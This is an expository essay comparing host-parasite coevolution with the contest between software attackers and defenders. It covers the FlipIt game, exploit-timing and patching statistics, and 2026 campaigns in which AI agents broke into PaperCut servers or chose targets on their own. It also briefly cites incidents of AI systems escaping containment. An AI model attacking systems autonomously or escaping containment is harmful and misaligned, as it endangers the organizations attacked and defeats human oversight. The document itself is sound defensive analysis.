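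dP/dt = ξe^(−δ) · HP/(1 + H) − dP

P is the number of parasites, H the number of hosts they can infect, ξ how well the parasites reproduce, and d their death rate. The antibiotic's effectiveness, 1 − e^(−δ), is the share of the parasites' reproduction it removes.

H/(1 + H) is always less than one, so the parasites must decline if ξe^(−δ) is smaller than d. An antibiotic is therefore sure to eliminate them if its effectiveness is above 1 − d/ξ. With ξ = 5 and d = 0.05, this threshold is 99%, close to the effectiveness needed in Anzia and Rabajante's simulations. If the parasites die much faster even without the antibiotic, with d = 1, the threshold falls to 80%, and an antibiotic that was 86.5% effective was enough in the simulations.

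The hosts escaped by getting rid of the parasites. Weaker treatment that only slowed the parasites down did not end the contest. In the first case, the cycles continued even when an antibiotic cut the parasites' reproduction by 63%.

Stopping antibiotic treatment too early could be worse for the hosts than never starting it. In Anzia and Rabajante's model, the host population crashed, and could even die out, when the antibiotic was withdrawn before the parasites were gone. This is probably because hosts had become abundant during the treatment, so the few surviving parasites could multiply very quickly. The model leaves out the evolution of resistance to the antibiotic, which would make the treatment harder to sustain.

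A combination of drugs can suppress HIV so thoroughly that the virus almost stops evolving, so antibodies no longer have to keep up with new variants. But the virus remains dormant in some cells, and it usually comes back within weeks if the patient stops taking the drugs.

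## How far does the biological account apply to attackers and defenders of software?

The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread much like a new parasite. In March, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows file sharing. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit for the flaw, apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency. In May, other attackers built the exploit into WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files, demanded a ransom and copied itself to other machines. It reached more than 200,000 computers, including some in British hospitals, almost two months after the patch came out. As with the flu vaccine, most of the delay came after the defenders knew what they needed.

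In biological terms, the new exploit was a mutation, and publishing it let it migrate to attackers who could not have made it themselves. Iteration time corresponds to generation time. Each comparison is only partly accurate.

### Matching the terms

Iteration can be very fast in software because both sides can practise in private. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that experiments and self-play, in which a system competes against itself, easily produce useful data in this field. An attacker can install the same antivirus program as the target and alter a malicious file until the program stops detecting it. The attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, and the target never sees the failures. A parasite, by contrast, has to make every attempt on a live host and may leave no offspring if it fails.

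The biological account fits defenders less well than attackers. A bacterium that inherits resistance has it from the moment it forms, whereas a computer gets a fix only after an engineer has written it and it has gone through the rest of the patch cycle.

New techniques supply variation, as mutations do. *A holistic and proactive approach to forecasting cyber threats* describes a typical course for a new kind of attack. The attack first appears in a few incidents, often in many variants, as with WannaCry, and becomes more common as more attackers learn it. Once defences improve, some attacks adapt and recover, while others decline without quite disappearing. WannaCry adapted after a researcher found that registering a certain web address stopped it from spreading. Within days, new versions checked a different address, but they still relied on the same flaw and could not use that flaw to enter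 a patched machine.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared real attacks that used AI with a standard catalogue of techniques, and its results cast doubt on the assumption that attackers with a wider range of techniques are more dangerous. The supply of flaws to exploit is growing, since AI can now search for them. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) mentions a contest in which seven teams' systems found 54 new vulnerabilities in four hours of computing.

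Sharing tools or threat information plays the role of migration. A bank that reports a malicious web address lets other banks block it before they are attacked, much as an immigrant host can bring in a useful form of resistance. Migration can also cause swamping, as in the two lakes, where immigrant parasites replaced residents. Sharing avoids this because an attacker who receives a useless tool can ignore it and keep the old ones.

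Sharing has its own drawback, because the other side may also learn from it. When many attackers use an exploit, the company that can patch it is more likely to notice. Attackers can likewise learn from a public warning about an attack what defenders have noticed.

### What people can do that parasites cannot

Unlike parasites, people can plan ahead. The fast-breeding parasites lost type b before they needed it, but an attacker can keep an exploit unused for years without selection eliminating it.

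Defenders can also prepare for attacks that nobody has made yet. According to *Advances in AI for web integrity, equity, and well-being*, online platforms usually update their detection systems after malicious users have changed their behaviour. The article recommends predicting these changes and training the systems on them in advance. Its author's team tested a Facebook system for detecting malicious users and found that manipulation could make it fail 26% of the time. A defender who finds such a weakness first does not have to follow the opponent, unlike the parasites in the phase-lag model.

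A fix can also be permanent. A computer with the WannaCry patch stays protected against that exploit, so patching resembles an arms race more than fluctuating selection. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* notes that a system designed and run by an ideal defender would have no vulnerabilities, so even an ideal attacker could not get in.

Real programs keep changing, though, and new code brings new flaws. If a company fixes a tenth of a program's flaws each month and adds five more with new features, the number of flaws will settle at 50, even if every fix is permanent.

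A software company with an automatic update system can change millions of machines at once and protect most of its customers overnight. This may be the biggest advantage that defenders of software have over slow-breeding hosts such as oaks. A resistance gene spreads through births, so even a very useful one needs many generations to become common in oaks.

The same uniformity is a weakness, since an exploit that works on one copy of a program usually works on all the others. A faulty update can also do widespread damage. In July 2024, one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals and banks have good reason to test updates before installing them, even though testing lengthens the patch cycle.

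Publishing a patch also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the program before and after the change and look where the two versions differ. The patch protects the people who install it but may put everyone else in more danger. Hosts do not have this problem, because one rabbit's resistance doesn't help the virus infect its neighbours. Releasing patches faster could therefore leave some defenders worse off unless they also install them faster.

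Finally, attackers can choose among defenders. *Asymmetry in host and parasitoid diffuse coevolution* notes that most later work on the Red Queen hypothesis has dealt with pairs of species. But a criminal who wants a ransom can try a hundred companies and ignore those that resist. If each company has a 95% chance of keeping the criminal out, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.6%, so the criminal can still profit when defenders are well ahead on average.

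Infecting many host species can slow a parasite's adaptation to each one, but a criminal can keep a separate tool for each kind of target.

### FlipIt, a game of covert takeovers

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) leaves out most of these complications, which makes it easier to see how much speed alone matters. It describes a game in which an attacker and a defender compete to control one resource, such as a server. Each has a button, and whoever pressed last is in control. Neither can see the other press, so players can find out who has control only by pressing, which carries a penalty. A player's score is the share of time spent in control minus the average penalty per unit of time.

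Suppose both players press at regular intervals, each starting at a random moment. The attacker presses once a day and the defender once every ten days. The defender's press comes at a random point between two of the attacker's, so on average the defender keeps the server for half a day before the attacker takes it back. That is half a day out of every ten, or 5% of the time. In general,

slower player's share of the time = slower player's rate / (2 × faster player's rate)

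When both players move equally often, each controls the server half the time. A defender who moves ten times as often as the attacker controls it 95% of the time. A defender who is far behind gains little from small improvements. Moving every five days instead of every ten raises the defender's share of the time only from 5% to 10%.

A defender may still have good reason to move slowly. Cleaning a server can mean shutting it down and paying people to rebuild it, while an attack may take only a deceptive email. Let k_D be the cost of a defender's move and k_A the cost of an attacker's, both measured in days of control. Van Dijk and colleagues worked out the rates at which neither player could score higher by changing speed alone. If the defender's moves cost more, these are

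defender's rate = k_A / (2k_D²)

attacker's rate = 1 / (2k_D)

If the attacker gives up more per move than the defender does, the two players swap places in the formulas. The table shows the results when the attacker gives up the equivalent of one day of control per attack.

| Cost of a defender's move | Defender moves every | Attacker moves every | Defender's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
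| 10 days | 200 days | 20 days | 5% |
| 2 days | 8 days | 4 days | 25% |
| 1 day | 2 days | 2 days | 50% |
| 0.5 days | 2 days | 4 days | 75% |
| 0.1 days | 2 days | 20 days | 95% |

If one player's moves cost a tenth as much as the other's, that player moves ten times as often. In the first row, the defender holds the server only 5% of the time because moving more often would cost more than the extra control is worth. Attacks cost little, but the attacker moves only every 20 days because the defender is so slow that attacking more often would gain little.

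A fast defender can also persuade the attacker to give up. In the fourth row, the defender moves every two days. If the defender moved slightly more often, each attack would win less than one day of control on average. That is less than the attack costs, so the attacker would do better to stop. The defender would then keep the server all the time at a cost of about 25% of its value, leaving a score of about 75%, compared with 50% in the table. But once the attacker has stopped, the defender is tempted to save money by slowing down, so the threat works only if the attacker believes that the defender will keep up the pace.

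If a defender moves at regular intervals and the attacker can find out when the last move was, the attacker can strike just after each move and keep control nearly all the time. Van Dijk and colleagues found that defenders do better if they vary the intervals at random. When an attack takes twice the resources of a defence, the best schedule of one common random type drives the attacker out and gives the defender a score of 50%. Adding a fixed wait after each move raised the score to 72% in simulations.

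### Where FlipIt fails to describe patching

In the game FlipIt, the faster player leads because every move succeeds. This is like assuming that a parasite always has the variant it needs, so the game cannot show that speed makes up for a shortage of working exploits. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest a variation in which moves sometimes fail. If half the slow defender's moves failed, its 5% share would fall to 2.5%.

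Moves in FlipIt also bring no lasting improvement. After a thousand moves by the defender, the next attack is as easy and effective as the first. A patch, by contrast, permanently closes one way in, so the attacker has to find another flaw or another target. But a patch may not remove an attacker who is already inside. Van Dijk and colleagues describe a version of the game in which patching undoes an attack that used a published exploit, but only reinstalling the software undoes one that used a zero-day.

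The original game suits defences that restore control without changing much else, such as resetting a password or rebuilding a server from a clean copy. But each move in the game is instantaneous, whereas an organization may need weeks to reset or repair all its machines.

*Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) criticizes the assumption that neither player knows who is in control. Attackers usually know which machines they have broken into, and defenders usually know something about the state of their own systems. *FlipThem* extends the game to several resources, because a real break-in often takes several steps, such as guessing a password and then exploiting a flaw. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) gives both players limited budgets and lets the attacker watch the defender. Researchers still use the periodic game as a starting point. *BG-FlipIn*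 (2025), for example, adds insiders to it.

The share of time in control can also be a poor guide to harm. A defender who moves daily against an attacker who moves every ten days controls the server 95% of the time, but each successful attack still gives the attacker about half a day. That is long enough to copy a customer database, and the attacker keeps the copy after the defender regains control.

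### Reading the lead from the timing of attacks

Real contests rarely come with known rates and costs, but the dates of attacks are often public. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, tried to use such dates to measure how well two sides were adapting to each other. They studied the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq up to the summer of 2010. For each province, they listed the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier and fitted the intervals between those days to the formula

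τ(n) = τ(1) n^(−b)

Here τ(1) is the first interval and τ(n) is the nth. The equation is a progress curve, which researchers have long used to describe how factories or surgical teams speed up with practice. If the first interval is 100 days and b is 0.5, the 10th is 32 days and the 100th is 10 days. If b is zero, the intervals stay the same, and if b is negative, they get longer.

Johnson and colleagues call the insurgents the Red Queen and the military the Blue King. In their model, the insurgents' lead, R, changes a little with each fatal day, and fatal days occur at a rate proportional to R. If the military never adapts, R grows by the same amount each time, and b is 1. If gains and losses are as random as coin tosses, the typical size of R grows as the square root of the number of fatal days, n, and b is 0.5. If the military promptly matches every advance, R and b both stay close to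 zero. The values of b for real provinces were spread around 0.5.

That July, Johnson and colleagues published a version in *Science* that also covered terrorist groups around the world. According to Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*, the researchers found that attacks with roadside bombs sped up less than other attacks, and took this as evidence that the military was adapting better to bombs. They also concluded that the military was containing the violence in the Afghan provinces of Kabul and Zabul, where the rate of fatal attacks was steady.

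But a steady rate doesn't show that the sides are even. If the insurgents had a large and constant lead, fatal days would be frequent but the intervals between them would not shrink, so b would be zero. Similarly, McLean and colleagues' predators and prey could both get faster while one stayed permanently ahead. Johnson and colleagues left out attacks that killed no soldiers because these happened almost every day and gave a flat curve. By their reasoning, a flat curve would mean the military was keeping up with insurgents who were attacking it almost every day.

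*The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a critique on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, also questions the choice of attacks. The curves for Afghanistan covered 440 fatal bomb attacks, about 2% of the bombs that the military had recorded as exploded or discovered, which numbered at least 21,000. For Iraq the share was about 1.4%. The critique also objects that the model leaves out civilians, whose support both sides were trying to win, and that the study did not properly test other explanations.

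Another blog post, *Predicting insurgent attacks with power laws, oh my*, criticizes the *Science* article for fitting curves but hardly testing any predictions on data not used in the fitting. This is a little harsh on the earlier version, in which Johnson and colleagues predicted how attacks would develop in each province without using that province's data. Their predictions for Kandahar, Kabul and Farah were fairly good, and they reported that even their worst prediction was of the right order of magnitude.

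Those predictions depended on a second pattern, which let them estimate b from the first interval alone:

b = 0.91 log₁₀ τ(1) − 1.25

Some of this pattern may come from the curve fitting rather than from the insurgents' behaviour. The pattern is equivalent to all the provinces' curves passing through one point, at around the 13th fatal day and an interval of about 24 days. Curves fitted to scattered data tend to cross like this anyway, because a curve that starts too high has to fall more steeply to fit the later intervals.

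### Other reasons attacks speed up

Attacks can become more frequent just because there are more attackers. Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, studied 910 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2008 and found that the typical interval between a group's attacks fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number it had already carried out. They explain this with a model in which attacks attract recruits, who form new cells. Each cell still takes the same time to plan an attack, but ten cells attack ten times as often as one.

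Their evidence fits this explanation fairly well. Among 80 groups with size estimates, larger ones had shorter intervals between attacks. More experienced groups did not carry out deadlier attacks. The size estimates were rough, so some learning could still have contributed. But a shrinking interval alone does not show that a group is adapting faster than its opponents.

Johnson later co-wrote a study, *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (Garcia-Bernardo, Dodds and Johnson, 2014), in which the opponent's adaptation had little to do with the timing of strikes. Drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen became more frequent at first and then less frequent. The people under attack had no air defences, so Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues attributed the change to the attacker's own resources and political constraints.

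The same kind of curve appears even where there is no enemy. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, studied repeated failures by applicants for American medical research grants, start-up founders and terrorist groups. The intervals between failures shrank roughly as in a progress curve among those who eventually succeeded, but did not shrink significantly among those who never did. Those who succeeded and those who didn't had about the same number of failures in a row.

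Yin and colleagues' model suggests why. Each attempt has many parts, and for each part a person either makes a new version or reuses the best one from the last few attempts. People who draw on enough past attempts keep what works, so they improve and need less time for the next try. Those who draw on too few keep replacing good parts and make no lasting progress. An attacker or defender who iterates quickly could have the same problem.

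Researchers have extended progress curves to computer attacks despite these difficulties. Johnson (2011), in *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events*, argued that the borders between insurgency, crime and cyberwar were blurring. Johnson, Sear and Illari (2023), in *Controlling bad-actor-AI activity at scale across online battlefields*, predicted that malicious uses of AI on social media would occur almost daily by early 2024. In the published version, they moved the date to mid-2024. They had no data on such uses, so they took the values for their curve from earlier cyberattacks, which assumes that misuse of AI would escalate in the same way.

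Counting attacks may be even less informative in software than in war, because attackers who can automate the work may attack far more often without recruiting anyone or getting any better at getting past defences. Clauset and Gleditsch thought a shortage of labour would still limit terrorist attacks by computer, though perhaps much less than physical ones.

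## How long do defenders have before a software flaw is exploited?

To judge which side is ahead, it helps to time how quickly each responds to a single flaw, because attack counts are a poor guide. Attackers need a working exploit, and each defender needs to install the patch before the exploit arrives. Security companies have timed both for several years.

Time-to-exploit is how long attackers take to start using a flaw after its patch comes out, and it is negative if they were already using the flaw by then. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, has published average times-to-exploit going back to 2018.

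| Period | Average time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

The last figure is an average over a small and unusual group of flaws, and it counts only the first attack on each. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes it to mean that exploitation routinely starts before a patch is out. If that were true of most flaws, there would be little point in hurrying to patch, but the average doesn't show that it is.

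### What the average measures

As far as anyone knows, attackers never use most flaws. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* reports that 48,172 flaws were published in 2025, and that only 357 of them (0.74%) were remotely exploitable, in use by attackers and backed by working demonstration code. Average time-to-exploit covers only flaws that attackers have exploited. Mandiant's time-to-exploit figure for 2024 is based on 112 flaws.

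People often make the same mistake with another statistic, that attackers exploit 28% or 29% of flaws within a day of publication. The figures come from the company VulnCheck, and they are shares of the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. If 29% of Qualys' 357 flaws were exploited that quickly, that would be about 100 flaws, or 0.2% of those published in 2025. Even a list with three times as many exploited flaws would bring the share to less than 1%. Griffith (2026), in *Stop Fighting the Astrophage*, invites the misreading by writing that nearly a third "are exploited before a CVE even exists" without saying a third of what. (A CVE is the public catalogue entry for a flaw.)

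With so few flaws, a single extreme value can also shift the average. Qualys lists a Windows flaw that attackers were using 182 days before its disclosure. In a set of 112, one such flaw lowers the average by 1.6 days, which is more than enough to turn a small positive average into −1. Outliers can also raise an average. Mandiant excluded 15 of them from its 2023 average, which was five days but would have been 47 if they had been included.

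The average time from patch to exploitation can fall without attackers getting faster. Suppose attackers start using zero-days, which defenders don't yet know about, an average of 30 days before the patch, and other flaws an average of 30 days after it. If 52% of exploited flaws are zero-days, the overall average is about −1 day. If the share rises to 62%, the average drops to about −7 days, although nobody has become quicker at turning a patch into an exploit.

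Zero-days seem to account for much of the worst damage. The three flaws that Mandiant most often saw attackers exploit in 2025 were all zero-days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Patches were still useful. At least two groups attacked Microsoft SharePoint servers before the patch for one of these flaws came out, but three more groups did so afterwards, and an organization that patched promptly could keep those three out.

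Most organizations are not the first victim, so the start of widespread attacks may matter more to them than the first attack. GreyNoise (2025), a company that monitors attacks across the internet, cites figures from the yearly data breach review by the telecoms company Verizon. Among flaws known to be exploited, the median time from disclosure to mass exploitation was five days, but it was zero days for flaws in "edge" devices, such as the firewalls and remote-access gateways that connect a company's network to the internet.

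The danger can also last for years. *The Verizon 2026 DBIR Confirms the Shift from Vulnerability Management* (Cribelar, 2026) describes Verizon's check of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to be exploited. The list had 1,526 flaws in February 2026, and 991 of them had been exploited in the previous 12 months. Nearly half of those 991 were under persistent attack. Of the persistently attacked flaws, 80% were registered before 2024, so defenders had had about two years to deal with them.

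### What "43 days to patch" counts

Most of the data on how long defenders have comes from Verizon's review. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a flaw, more than began with stolen passwords and other credentials, for the first time in 19 years. So nearly a third of breaches depend on whether attackers exploit a flaw before defenders patch it.

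According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the median time to fully patch a flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities was 43 days across 13,000 organizations, up from 32 the year before. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%.

The rise in patching time from 32 to 43 days may be overstated. According to ASIS International, the 32-day figure in Verizon's 2025 review covers edge devices, which organizations had worked especially hard to patch. GreyNoise reports a median of 38 days for all known-exploited flaws in the same review. If 38 is the right comparison, patching slowed by five days rather than eleven. The drop in the share of flaws fully fixed, from 38% to 26%, is a consistent comparison because both figures cover all known-exploited flaws.

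The 43-day median also almost certainly leaves out the flaws that organizations had not finished patching. If they had finished patching only 26% of the flaws, nobody could yet know the median for the whole set, because that requires at least half to be finished.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports another figure from the same research that looks much better, a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records, each covering one flaw on one machine. An organization has fully patched a flaw only when it has fixed every affected machine.

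The two measures can give very different figures for the same patching. In the latest year of Qualys' data, organizations had fixed 91% of the machine-level cases by the end of the period. Suppose an organization has 14 affected machines, each with an independent 91% chance of getting the patch, and that among the machines that will get it, half of those still waiting do so every nine days. The organization will patch all 14 only 27% of the time, and when it does, the last machine will take a median of about 39 days. These results are close to Verizon's 26% and 43 days. Real organizations range from a handful of machines to many thousands, and their machines do not get patched independently, but the two sets of figures do not contradict each other.

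An attacker usually needs only one unpatched machine to get in, so the slower, organization-wide figure is often more relevant. For an attack like WannaCry, which locked every computer it could reach, the number of exposed machines matters more.

### How exposure depends on both clocks

To see how the two times combine, suppose defenders patch half of the remaining exposed systems every 43 days. Verizon's median is not really a half-life, but it gives a plausible speed for an illustration. The share of systems still exposed t days after the patch comes out is then

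exposed share = 2^(−t/43)

The table shows how many systems are exposed when an exploit arrives at each of Mandiant's average times to exploitation. The last column is for defenders who patch twice as fast.

| Exploit arrives | Exposed, 43-day half-life | Exposed, 21.5-day half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Day 63 | 36% | 13% |
| Day 44 | 49% | 24% |
| Day 32 | 60% | 36% |
| Day 5 | 92% | 85% |
| Before the patch | 100% | 100% |

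When exploits took 63 days to arrive, patching twice as fast would have protected almost two thirds of the systems that were otherwise exposed. When an exploit arrives on day 5, patching twice as fast lowers exposure only from 92% to 85%. To bring exposure back to the earlier level of 36%, defenders would need to patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 3.4 days, which is more than 12 times as fast as before.

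Faster patching can't stop an exploit that arrives before the patch, but it can still reduce the harm from later attacks. The table understates this benefit because it counts exposure only when the first exploit appears. If attacks continue at a steady rate for months, the total time that machines spend exposed matters more. With a 43-day half-life, the average machine is exposed for 62 days after the patch comes out. Halving the half-life cuts this to 31 days and roughly halves the number of machines that attackers reach after the patch.

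Qualys measured exposure to Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Windows support tool, by multiplying the number of vulnerable machines by the days each stayed vulnerable. The average organization had about 400 vulnerable machines, which accumulated about 12,000 machine-days of exposure in the 30 days before disclosure, when attackers were already using the flaw. The machines accumulated another 6,200 in the first 23 days after disclosure and 14,600 after that, as organizations slowly dealt with the remaining ones. Patching twice as fast would have halved the exposure after disclosure but not the 12,000 machine-days before it, so total exposure would have fallen by about a third.

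### The measured patching curve

Real patching follows a half-life only loosely. For the year from November 2024 to October 2025, Qualys measured the share of cases that remained open after CISA added a flaw to its list. The table compares these shares with the 43-day half-life and with a simple mixture in which three quarters of machines have a half-life of nine days and the rest have one of 220 days.

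| Days after listing | Still open, measured | 43-day half-life | Mixture of fast and slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 68% | 89% | 68% |
| 28 | 35% | 64% | 32% |
| 91 | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| 182 | 13% | 5% | 14% |
| 364 | 9% | 0.3% | 8% |

Defenders patch much faster at first than the 43-day half-life implies, and much more slowly later. The mixture fits fairly well, which makes sense because some kinds of machine are far easier to patch than others. Among 52 well-documented flaws that Qualys studied, the median time to patch laptops and other personal machines was consistently under 14 days, but for one flaw in Cisco's network equipment the median was 232 days.

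If the mixture is roughly right, patching the fast machines even sooner would still help against quick exploits. Halving their half-life to 4.5 days would cut the share of all machines exposed at day 5 from 76% to 59%. By day 91 it would make almost no difference, because nearly all the machines still exposed would be slow ones.

The measured times to fix a flaw aren't exactly comparable with time-to-exploit because they count from the date CISA listed it, which can be well after the patch. In the latest year, organizations had already fixed 12% of cases before the listing. Counting from the listing also makes defenders look a little faster than counting from the patch would, since it omits any earlier days when machines were exposed.

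Qualys argues that the number of flaws has overwhelmed defenders, who have not slowed down. The number of cases in its data grew from 69 million to 527 million in three years. The median time to close a case was nine days in both of the last two years, but the share still open after 28 days rose from 27% to 35%, or from about 80 million cases to 184 million. If this explanation is right, a side can fall behind without slowing down, because it has more to adapt to.

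The volume of work surely matters, since Eclypsium quotes Verizon as finding that the median organization had 50% more critical flaws to patch than a year earlier. The steady nine days is weaker evidence that speed held up, because it covers only cases that organizations closed and leaves out those still open, even after months. Part of the growth from 69 million also reflects data from more organizations.

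Abbasi also reports Verizon's suggestion that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching by people, a maximum speed they cannot exceed. Organizations fixed only 30% to 40% of cases within a week of detection in each of the four years, despite new tools and more pressure to act. But personal computers and network equipment are patched at such different speeds that the limit cannot be universal. It probably depends more on how organizations test and approve changes. Qualys sells software that automates patching, so it has an interest in the conclusion that people cannot patch any faster.

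### When attackers moved ahead

Comparing average exploitation and patching times gives a rough date for when attackers moved ahead. In 2020 and early 2021, Mandiant's average time-to-exploit was about equal to Verizon's 2025 patching average of 43 days, and it fell below that in 2021–22. Using the 2025 figure for earlier years is a little unfair, but older patching data give much the same answer. In Qualys' first year of data, from November 2021 to October 2022, organizations took an average of 79.5 days to fix a flaw after detecting it, counting only the cases they closed, while the average time-to-exploit was 32 days.

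In Qualys' set of 52 flaws, attackers were exploiting 26 before disclosure and another three on the day of disclosure. For 88% of the flaws, the average organization took longer to patch than attackers took to begin. These include about 17 flaws that attackers first exploited after the day of disclosure, when defenders had some warning. For example, attackers first used one flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server software 71 days after disclosure, but the average organization took 242 days to fix it. Qualys chose flaws with a complete record of exploitation and acknowledges that this may favor famous attacks, so the 88% should not be applied to exploited flaws in general.

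AI agents had little to do with this. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* lists seven confirmed incidents in which AI systems either attacked with some autonomy or escaped containment, the earliest in November 2025. The average time-to-exploit had already turned negative in 2024. Kutscher, whose company investigated hundreds of break-ins, does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributes most of them to ordinary human and organizational failures.

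In its announcement, Verizon says AI is shrinking the time defenders have from months to hours, but acknowledges that its data are from 2025 and predate the latest models. By Mandiant's count, the average time to exploitation was already down to five days in 2023, so most of any fall from months had happened by then.

Attackers also saved time by speeding up the handover between groups. In some criminal operations, one group breaks in and a second takes over to steal data or demand a ransom. Kutscher reports that the median delay between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so no separate handover is needed.

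Building exploits used to be slow, skilled work. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits for flaws that were not publicly known. After finding a flaw, developers took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit. The flaws stayed secret for almost seven years on average, so an attacker with a stock of such exploits could be well ahead of defenders without working quickly. This is one reason the time needed to build an exploit differs from the time-to-exploit.

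### What AI changed in 2026

The most detailed account of an AI-assisted campaign concerns PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing. PaperCut published a security advisory about flaws in the program on August 27, 2026. GreyNoise later reconstructed the work of one attacker, probably a Russian speaker, who started working on the flaws four days after the advisory.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
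|---|---|
| August 31, 14:45 | The attacker begins with an empty workspace |
| August 31, 18:40 | First break-in, at a target in Australia |
| August 31, 21:00 | Full control of that target's network |
| September 1, 08:30 | Hundreds of AI agents begin the main campaign |
| 26 seconds later | 11 organizations broken into |
| One hour later | 78 organizations broken into |
| September 2, 15:46 | Last break-in that GreyNoise observed |

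In about two days, the attacker broke into at least 440 PaperCut servers, nearly half of them in education. GreyNoise could identify 395 of the affected organizations, which were in 48 countries. The attacker used a DeepSeek model to run the agents.

The attacker went from nothing to a first victim in just under four hours. That is less than a hundredth of RAND's 22 days, but the gap doesn't show how much AI sped up the work, because RAND's developers were working on secret flaws, while this attacker had a published advisory and a patch to learn from. The time needed to build an exploit could once have given defenders a few weeks to patch, but here it gave them almost none.

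Given the 43-day half-life, about 92% of vulnerable systems would still have been exposed when the main campaign began, on the fifth day after the patch. If the attacker had started preparing on the same day but needed 22 days, the campaign would have begun around day 26, with 66% exposed. The delay would have helped defenders substantially, but most of the vulnerable systems would still have been exposed.

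The attacker began only after most of the time between the patch and the campaign had passed. An organization that patched on the first weekend would have been safe from this attacker. But SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* reports that others were already exploiting the flaws when the emergency patches came out. The flaws therefore count as zero-days, and their time-to-exploit would have been the same without the AI campaign. Because that statistic is based on the first attack, it does not reflect later ones, even if AI makes them much larger.

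WannaCry had already spread rapidly without AI, but its makers needed about a month to prepare it after someone else had published the exploit. Preparation was faster in the PaperCut campaign, and the agents could also continue with different tasks once they were inside. At one American high school, they went from the first break-in to full control of the network in seven minutes.

GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full control at only 12 organizations, about 3% of those it identified. The attacker also collected login credentials at 280 of the 440 servers. The number of organizations under full control was small partly because the attacker did not follow up on every break-in and sometimes left a compromised organization alone for days. At least one target also kept the attacker out with an ordinary web firewall. Where the attacker did gain full control, it took between five minutes and almost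 two and a half hours, so the time needed to break in was no longer the limit.

In another 2026 campaign, AI did less of the damage itself. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a Chinese-speaking attacker who had an AI system look for targets and start attacks without further instructions. The attacker carried out the break-ins with confirmed impact manually. According to *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), by UT Austin RSOC, a security center at the University of Texas, ordinary good configuration stopped the AI's attacks. The AI moved quickly through targets and tools, but its speed did not put it ahead of defenders with well-configured systems.

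Some attackers are also automating the step from patch to exploit. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, November 2026) reports that Google found an AI framework built for this purpose. Such a tool would shorten the time attackers need to develop an exploit without changing how long defenders take to patch.

Attackers may be able to act before a patch is released. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, helps maintain OCaml, a programming language whose developers work largely in public. They may share a proposed security fix for discussion before they release it. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's account of one such fix in August. Attempts to exploit a flaw would normally have taken a few days to appear, and a release within a week or two would have been reasonable. This time, suspicious requests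 reached his website within about ten minutes.

The ten-minute figure comes from one observation at one site, and websites receive suspicious requests all the time, so the speed could be partly coincidence. The requests were also only attempts, which take far less work than successful attacks. Madhavapeddy's own test is stronger evidence. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that his AI agents could find the flaw when they knew only roughly what it was about, so he could have exploited it well before the public patch.

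The usual protection against this is an embargo, in which the few people who know about a flaw keep quiet until a fix is ready. Embargoes work if outsiders need the details to find the flaw. If a vague description is enough, a careless remark or an unexplained burst of activity among the developers could reveal it. Willison therefore doubts that existing embargo practices in open-source software can keep working.

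OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), a public record of what appears to be the same flaw, gives August 11 as the day someone reported it privately and August 14 as the day the proposed fix became public. Three days is fast for volunteers, but once they posted the fix, anyone could study it, while ordinary users still had no new version to install. An attack in that gap would count as a zero-day, with a negative time-to-exploit, even if the attacker had learned of the flaw from the published fix.

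## How much faster can AI make the defence?

After the OCaml developers had written a fix, their users still had to wait for a release. AI mainly speeds up the work before a release. It can find a flaw and write a fix within hours, and during 2026 it found flaws much faster than people could deal with them. Defenders gain less from AI when more of the patch cycle still has to wait for a person.

### From flaw to installed fix

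Suppose the missing check in the photograph program is in an open-source library, code that anyone can build into their own programs. Two volunteers maintain the library in their spare time. A photo app and the software in a hospital's X-ray machine both contain copies of it.

Because the code is public, researchers and attackers can both use AI systems to search it for vulnerabilities overnight, without asking the volunteers who maintain it.

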